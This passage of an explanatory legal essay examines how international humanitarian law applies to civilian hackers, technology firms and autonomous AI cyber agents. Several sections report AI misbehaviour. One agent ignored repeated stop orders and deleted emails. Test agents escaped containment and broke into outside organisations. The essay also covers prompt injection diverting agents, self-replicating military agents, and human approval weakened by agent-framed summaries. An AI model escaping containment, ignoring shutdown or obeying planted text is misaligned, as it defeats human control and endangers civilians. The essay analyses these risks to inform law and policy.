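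Most reports probably have less effect. Peperkamp notes that each is likely to be only one of many contributions from different people and sources. Mačák, in *Will the centre hold* (2023), also argues that digital help amounts to direct participation only in narrow circumstances. Many people who film soldiers are not helping an army. They may want to warn their families or record a crime, and a soldier watching from across the street cannot tell why they are filming. Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues (2025), in *From hackers to tech companies*, therefore conclude that soldiers may not treat someone as a participant merely because that person appears to be filming them.

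McDonald (2025), in *Digital Connectivity and Digital Informants in War*, sees a practical problem with this restrictive approach. At its extreme, civilians could be attacked only during the second or so it takes them to send the information, and no soldier could time an attack so precisely. In effect, civilians could help direct artillery fire while keeping their protection. But McDonald finds a broad approach just as troubling, since it could make targets of people who work out where a military base is from public photographs and post it online. He wants armies to train soldiers for such encounters, because otherwise each unit will improvise.

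*Smart Tactics or Risky Behaviour* (2023), by the Dutch research institute HCSS, quotes a Russian soldier whose account shows the dangers of a broad approach: "If someone had a phone – we were allowed to shoot them." HCSS says Russian authorities may have planted the story to excuse killings. If soldiers did receive such permission, it was unlawful on any reading, because having a phone does not show how its owner uses it.

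The same test applies to hackers. A civilian who disrupts an army's communications during a war probably takes a direct part in hostilities. One who floods a bank's website with traffic may not, because the harm may be too slight or too remote from the fighting. The operation may still break IHL, which binds civilians whose acts are connected to the conflict, and the hacker's own state has a duty to suppress such violations. Greipl and colleagues also discuss operations with a delayed effect, where many lawyers would say that the civilian loses protection only while still in control. That limit is harder to apply to someone who launches an autonomous agent.

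Greipl and colleagues argue that governments that ask civilians for help should at least explain the risks, for example through in-app warnings during installation and use, and must take feasible steps to keep children from taking part. Peperkamp considers informing people a moral minimum. Uploading a photograph to a familiar government app does not feel like an act of war, so users may not realise that they are putting themselves in danger.

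### Technology firms that serve armed forces

In *Cyberattacks, information operations, AI and lethal autonomous weapons systems challenge our realm* (2024), Olejnik similarly warned that technology firms providing armed forces with cybersecurity, cloud computing or communications risk having their equipment, and even their employees, treated as lawful targets. He advised civilians not to become military objectives voluntarily, "especially unconsciously".

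The warning is sound, but it groups equipment with employees, which the law treats differently. Equipment may be attacked once it meets the definition of a military objective, whereas civilian employees stay protected unless they take a direct part in hostilities. A data centre that runs an army's targeting software could become a lawful target, but the technicians who maintain its cooling system would remain civilians, and an attacker would have to count the expected harm to them when assessing proportionality.

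Whether employees take a direct part in hostilities depends on what they do, and a contract with an armed force is not decisive. Greipl and colleagues consider that defending military networks against cyber operations could amount to direct participation, but that sharing threat information to protect civilian systems does not. They also exclude developing and selling malware, which they compare to working in a munitions factory. They find it harder to classify staff who protect a power company without knowing whether the intruders are criminals or an enemy army, because those staff cannot tell whether their work has any link to the war.

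Under a UN norm, states should not harm public emergency response teams, but the experts at the ICRC's 2020 meeting suggested that a team might lose this protection if it defended infrastructure that had become a military objective. In Britain and Australia the national team belongs to a signals intelligence agency that also takes part in offensive operations. Olejnik suggests that states might separate civilian teams from military ones more clearly.

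Equipment is a military objective only if attacking it offers a definite military advantage, which is often the harder condition to meet. Data networks can reroute traffic when one part fails, so destroying a single server may gain the attacker nothing, and in that case the server remains a civilian object. A firm has less of this protection if an army depends on one of its systems and has no substitute for it.

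Greipl and colleagues recommend that firms keep military customers' data and services on separate equipment where feasible. An attacker can then strike the military part without cutting off hospitals or banks that use the same provider. Separation also makes the military part easier to identify and attack, so it protects civilian customers more than it protects the firm. It can be expensive or technically impossible, and some of the work must be done before a war begins. Lawyers have not settled how far a state's duty to take precautions requires such separation.

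## AI and autonomous cyber tools

The law of targeting binds the people who plan and decide on attacks, and software can now make some of their decisions. Olejnik has written little about what this means for the law. In his 2024 post on cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, he agrees with the ICRC that technology is outpacing the discussion of rules. He gives AI and lethal autonomous weapons one short paragraph, which raises concerns about accountability, compliance with IHL and the potential for indiscriminate harm. He expects the risk of civilian casualties to grow as AI systems take on more decisions, and writes that what happens by 2029 "is simply unimaginable", but he proposes no remedy.

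Olejnik's later remarks on AI agents, programs that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal, concern ordinary computer security. In *Security vulnerabilities in AI-powered web browsers*, he explains how an AI browser can mistake text on a web page for an instruction from its user. In *When your AI agent publishes internal data*, he describes an agent that published a security company's internal material on ClawdINT, his site for assessments written by AI agents. He concludes that an agent will use every system it can reach unless someone limits its permissions. In a Mastodon post of April 2026, he wrote that AI gives attackers "asymmetric benefits" because patching remains slow, but the post links to a report hosted by the Cloud Security Alliance and may summarise that report rather than give his own view. He does not discuss in any of these whether an autonomous cyber tool can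 be lawful.

### How much the software decides

At the lowest level of autonomy, AI advises a human operator, who decides what to do with the advice. For example, a Russian military intelligence unit known as Forest Blizzard has used language models to research satellite communications and radar relevant to Ukraine's armed forces, as Saito, Godsoe and Phan recount in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026). If the advice is bad, the legal question is whether it was reasonable to rely on it, just as it would be with bad advice from a colleague.

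AI can also write the code. Google reported in November 2025 that Russian military hackers were using AI to write malware scripts aimed at Ukrainian organisations, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025). A person still launches the malware, though perhaps without fully understanding it. Russian malware that Ukraine's computer emergency response team discovered in July 2025 left less to its operators. While running, it used a language model to write the commands for exploring a system and stealing data, as Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes.

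An agent also chooses the order of its steps, and sometimes its targets. In 2025 Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80–90% of the operation. People started the campaign and made a few important decisions, such as how much data to take. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* that people spent at most 20 minutes on key phases in which Claude worked for several hours. Claude also invented some of its findings, which hindered the attackers.

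A year later Google described what it called the first cyberattack without direct human involvement. The Polish news site naTemat reported in *Żywy haker już niepotrzebny* that a team of AI agents, probably from Russia, searched websites for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and launched it immediately. Such systems weaken the 2019 estimate that producing a physical effect takes four to ten specialists.

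### When no person judges each step

Suppose an army launches an agent to disrupt the enemy's military supply network and lets it choose which computers to disable. The agent finds a server that schedules both fuel convoys and deliveries to hospitals.

When an autonomous agent selects a server to attack, the rule of distinction requires the attacker to do everything feasible to verify that the server is a military objective. Whether it is one depends on how the enemy is using it at the time, and a commander who approved an attack on "the supply network" has never considered that particular server. The commander may rely on the agent's classification only if there is good reason to trust it. That trust is easier to justify on a closed military network than in a commercial cloud, where the agent must infer each customer's business from traffic and file names.

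Proportionality is harder to delegate, because the value of stopping the convoys depends on the rest of the campaign, about which the agent may have no information. If nobody will reassess the operation after launch, the commander has to weigh in advance all the attacks that the agent might carry out. The legal test covers only what a reasonable commander could have foreseen. This does not reward the use of unpredictable tools, because a commander who cannot estimate the likely harm cannot make the required assessment, and uncontrollable effects would make the attack indiscriminate.

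The duty to take precautions continues after launch. Article 57 requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. Somebody must therefore be able to notice the problem and stop the agent. Saito and colleagues recount a civilian example from February 2026, in which a user asked an agent to review an inbox and only suggest deletions. When the agent condensed its working memory, it lost that restriction and began deleting emails. It ignored repeated orders to stop until the user shut down the process. An army would need a way to shut down an agent even if it ignores orders.

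People do not have to judge every step to comply with these rules. Mapping a network is not normally an attack, but disabling a server may be. An army could let an agent find its own way into a network and require a person to approve each harmful action, much as the Chinese hackers kept the decision about how much data to take. This would preserve the human command that the ICRC's experts recommended where it matters most. However, Saito and colleagues argue that approval becomes a weaker safeguard as systems get better at generating and framing the options they present. For example, an officer who sees only the agent's summary may never learn about the hospital deliveries.

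An agent that copies itself would be much harder to supervise. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), Dubber and Lazar argue that autonomous military cyber agents create a credible path to catastrophe. Such agents could spread copies of themselves across many systems, which makes them harder to contain than any physical weapon. Dubber and Lazar want states to limit the spread of these tools, build defensive AI and make sure essential services can run without computers.

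In a 2026 laboratory experiment, the CleverHans Lab, a machine-learning security group at the University of Toronto, built a worm that runs AI models on its victims' own hardware. It needs no commercial AI service, so no AI company can switch it off. But an army can leave out self-replication, and the same model confined to a few named servers would be much easier to use lawfully.

### A civilian who only launches the agent

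Autonomy also complicates the question of when a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities. Saito and colleagues compare three scenarios, and assume in each that the harm is serious enough and linked to the war:

1. A volunteer asks a language model to draft a script that floods Russian military systems with traffic, edits the script and launches the attack by hand.
2. A hacktivist, or politically motivated hacker, uses an agent that proposes ways to exploit a system, and approves each step before the agent takes it.
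3. A hacktivist tells a group of agents to find and exploit flaws in the network of a Russian military logistics provider, then leaves. Over hours or days, a planning agent divides the work among specialised agents.

Nobody has documented civilians in the war in Ukraine using a system like the last one, but Saito and colleagues consider the technical barrier low.

Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act causes harm directly if the harm follows in "one causal step". An act that fails this test can still qualify if it is an integral part of "a concrete and coordinated tactical operation" that directly causes the harm. The volunteer with the script and the hacktivist who approves each step both meet the one-step test, because a person carries out or authorises the harmful act.

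Saito and colleagues argue that a hacktivist who leaves the agents to work alone meets neither test. After the launch, the agents choose which flaws to exploit, what code to use and when to act, so many steps separate the launch from the harm. The alternative test covers teams of people, such as a drone crew, but nobody else takes part here. It also requires a "concrete" operation, and the details of this one do not exist yet when the hacktivist acts. By default, the hacktivist falls into the same category as a weapons manufacturer and keeps full protection from attack, which Saito and colleagues consider contrary to the purpose of the rule.

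Saito and colleagues' reading is hard to reconcile with the guidance's treatment of mines. The guidance accepts that mines, booby traps, timed devices and computer network attacks can cause harm directly, however long the delay. Saito and colleagues reply that someone who lays a mine has already decided whom it will attack, and that the mine only carries out this decision. But a person who lays a mine does not know who will step on it. Their stronger argument is that a mine follows a fixed rule, whereas an agent works out how to cause harm from information it gathers later.

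The guidance does not clearly make that difference decisive. It treats making or transporting weapons as indirect participation, but in those cases someone else usually still has to decide to attack. The hacktivist's launch of the agent is the last human decision, as laying the mine is, so it can reasonably count as direct participation. Saito and colleagues themselves stress that the guidance classifies people, not AI systems. If an agent cannot be a participant, it is more natural to treat it as the hacktivist's weapon than as an independent actor that breaks the causal chain.

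The paper still identifies a real ambiguity, because the "one causal step" test was already vague before AI. The Tallinn Manual experts could not agree on whether supplying malware, knowing that someone will use it for an attack, is direct participation in hostilities.

Even if launching an AI agent counts as direct participation in hostilities, the launch may last only minutes. A hacktivist who then walks away could regain civilian protection before anyone traces the attack, while one who stays to supervise the agent would remain a lawful target for longer. This gives civilians a reason to leave their agents unsupervised, although supervision would best protect other civilians.

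To make such cases easier to classify, Saito and colleagues propose recording how much the human specified at launch, which they call "goal-specification granularity". They distinguish five levels:

| Level | What the person specifies | What the system chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target, method and steps | Nothing of substance |
| 2 | Target and type of method | The specific technique |
| 3 | Target | The method |
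| 4 | A group of targets, such as one installation | Particular targets and the method |
| 5 | Only an objective | Targets, methods and execution |

They think existing law works easily at levels 1 and 2 and with some difficulty at levels 3 and 4, but fails at level 5. They put the absent hacktivist at level 5, but the hacktivist names a particular logistics provider, which looks more like level 4. The gap in the law may therefore be narrower than they suggest.

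They propose that companies hosting AI agents record the level each time a customer deploys one. They acknowledge that hacktivists can avoid this by running agents on their own computers, that the companies have little incentive to keep the records, and that users could disguise a broad goal as a series of narrow instructions. The idea may work better inside armed forces, which can order their own units to keep logs. After an attack on the shared server, a log would show whether a commander had named it as a target or left the choice to the agent.

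### Agents that left their tests

Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* recounts how AI agents broke into outside organisations in the summer of 2026 while companies were testing the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's Claude models entered at least three other organisations, according to ZNetwork's *Escape Velocity*. IHL did not apply to these incidents because the companies were testing their own products in peacetime.

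The incidents test Olejnik's 2019 argument that an indiscriminate tool requires someone to design and release it deliberately. Nobody had designed these agents to attack the organisations they entered. ZNetwork reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly sealed test environment after apparently working out that they needed more tools to finish their task.

A tool can now hit unintended targets without anyone deliberately making it spread. Human decisions still matter, since people trained the models to hack, set them a goal and built test environments that failed to contain them, but those decisions suggest carelessness rather than intent. An analyst can find the code that makes a worm spread and infer what its author wanted. An AI agent may have no such code, because it can use the same general skill to break into its intended target and others.

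Lack of intent would be no excuse under IHL, just as it would be none for a carelessly written worm. After these incidents, a commander could hardly claim that a poorly confined agent entering the wrong network was unforeseeable. Criminal liability is harder to establish, because war crimes generally require intent or, on some views, recklessness. A state could therefore be responsible for an unlawful attack for which no individual is guilty. This is one form of the accountability problem that Olejnik mentions but does not explain.

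His warning about browsers suggests a further danger in war, although he has not made that connection himself. If an agent can mistake text it reads for an instruction, an enemy could plant text that diverts an intruding agent to a civilian system that neither its operator nor its developer chose to target. Armed forces may test their agents more carefully than companies do, but they will also use them on networks whose owners are trying to deceive them.

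### Rules for military AI

In May 2021 the ICRC asked states to adopt new binding rules on autonomous weapons. It recommended banning those whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For the rest, it proposed human supervision and limits on their targets and on the duration, area and situations of their use.

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A speaker at a session recorded in Digital Watch's *AI and Cybersecurity* took this definition to include weapons used in cyberspace. Whether it covers software depends partly on what counts as force. An agent that wrecks a generator fits the definition well. One that disables a bank's computers fits only if loss of function counts as force, a question close to the dispute over what counts as an attack. Some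 of the proposed limits on autonomous weapons also suit missiles better than software. Using a weapon only where no civilians are present, for example, is more practical with a missile, because few networks are free of civilian data.

The same speaker pointed out that the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons works under a treaty on conventional weapons. A separate UN forum deals with information and communications technologies, so a purely digital weapon could receive little attention in either.

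Most governments hold that existing law already governs military AI. The non-binding UN General Assembly Resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, affirms that international law applies throughout the life cycle of AI in the military domain. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* describes this as the prevailing consensus among states. Those who consider existing law sufficient argue that no new treaty is needed because the law already binds commanders, who must not use an agent if they cannot do so in line with distinction, proportionality and precautions.

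This shows that the law applies to autonomous tools, but it leaves unclear to a commander how narrow an agent's instructions must be or when a person must intervene. New rules could settle both points, but only if the states most likely to use these tools accept them.

States could answer these questions now through legal review under Article 36. The law does not require them to publish their reviews, and only a minority of states are known to have a formal procedure. An agent is harder to review than a missile because its behaviour depends on the model, its permissions and the instructions it receives. A review of the model alone would miss much of the risk, and an update could make an earlier review obsolete. Reviewers could approve an agent only for certain networks and actions, and require a new review after any significant change.

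Governments are adopting the technology. In its cyber strategy of March 2026, the American government promises to rapidly adopt AI agents for "network defense and disruption", according to Kraprayoon and Ee's *When AI runs the operations*. The AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare* reported that spring that the Pentagon had announced an "AI-First" strategy in January and that fully autonomous AI weapons were not in use. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) see a governance gap in Europe and urge the European Union to monitor AI agents in real time, invest in AI defences and depend less on American models.

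### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist who studies cyber conflict, argues that AI favours defence. Intruders have to deceive people and systems, while defenders have to detect deception, and he thinks AI is better suited to detection. The false findings that hindered the Chinese hackers in 2025 fit his view.

The opposite case rests on how quickly the tools have improved. Just Security reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, leading models scored near zero on expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 but solved 60% by late autumn. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that two models could complete simulated network intrusions without human help. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues argue in *The End of the Gray Zone?* (2026) that AI-enabled cyber operations now rival physical force. These test results weaken Maschmeyer's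 argument where an attack depends on finding technical flaws, but less where an intruder has to stay hidden for months, because a simulated break-in does not test that.

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, which is one reason for optimism. Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking* reports that Alexander Babuta of the Alan Turing Institute was optimistic about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. However, finding a flaw does not fix it, and Olejnik writes in his April post that the burden on defenders grows because patching has limits.

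The balance may also differ from one defender to another. A large cloud company can run AI defences around the clock and repair its own software within hours. A hospital with 15-year-old equipment has to wait for the manufacturer to fix a flaw, even if AI has already found it.
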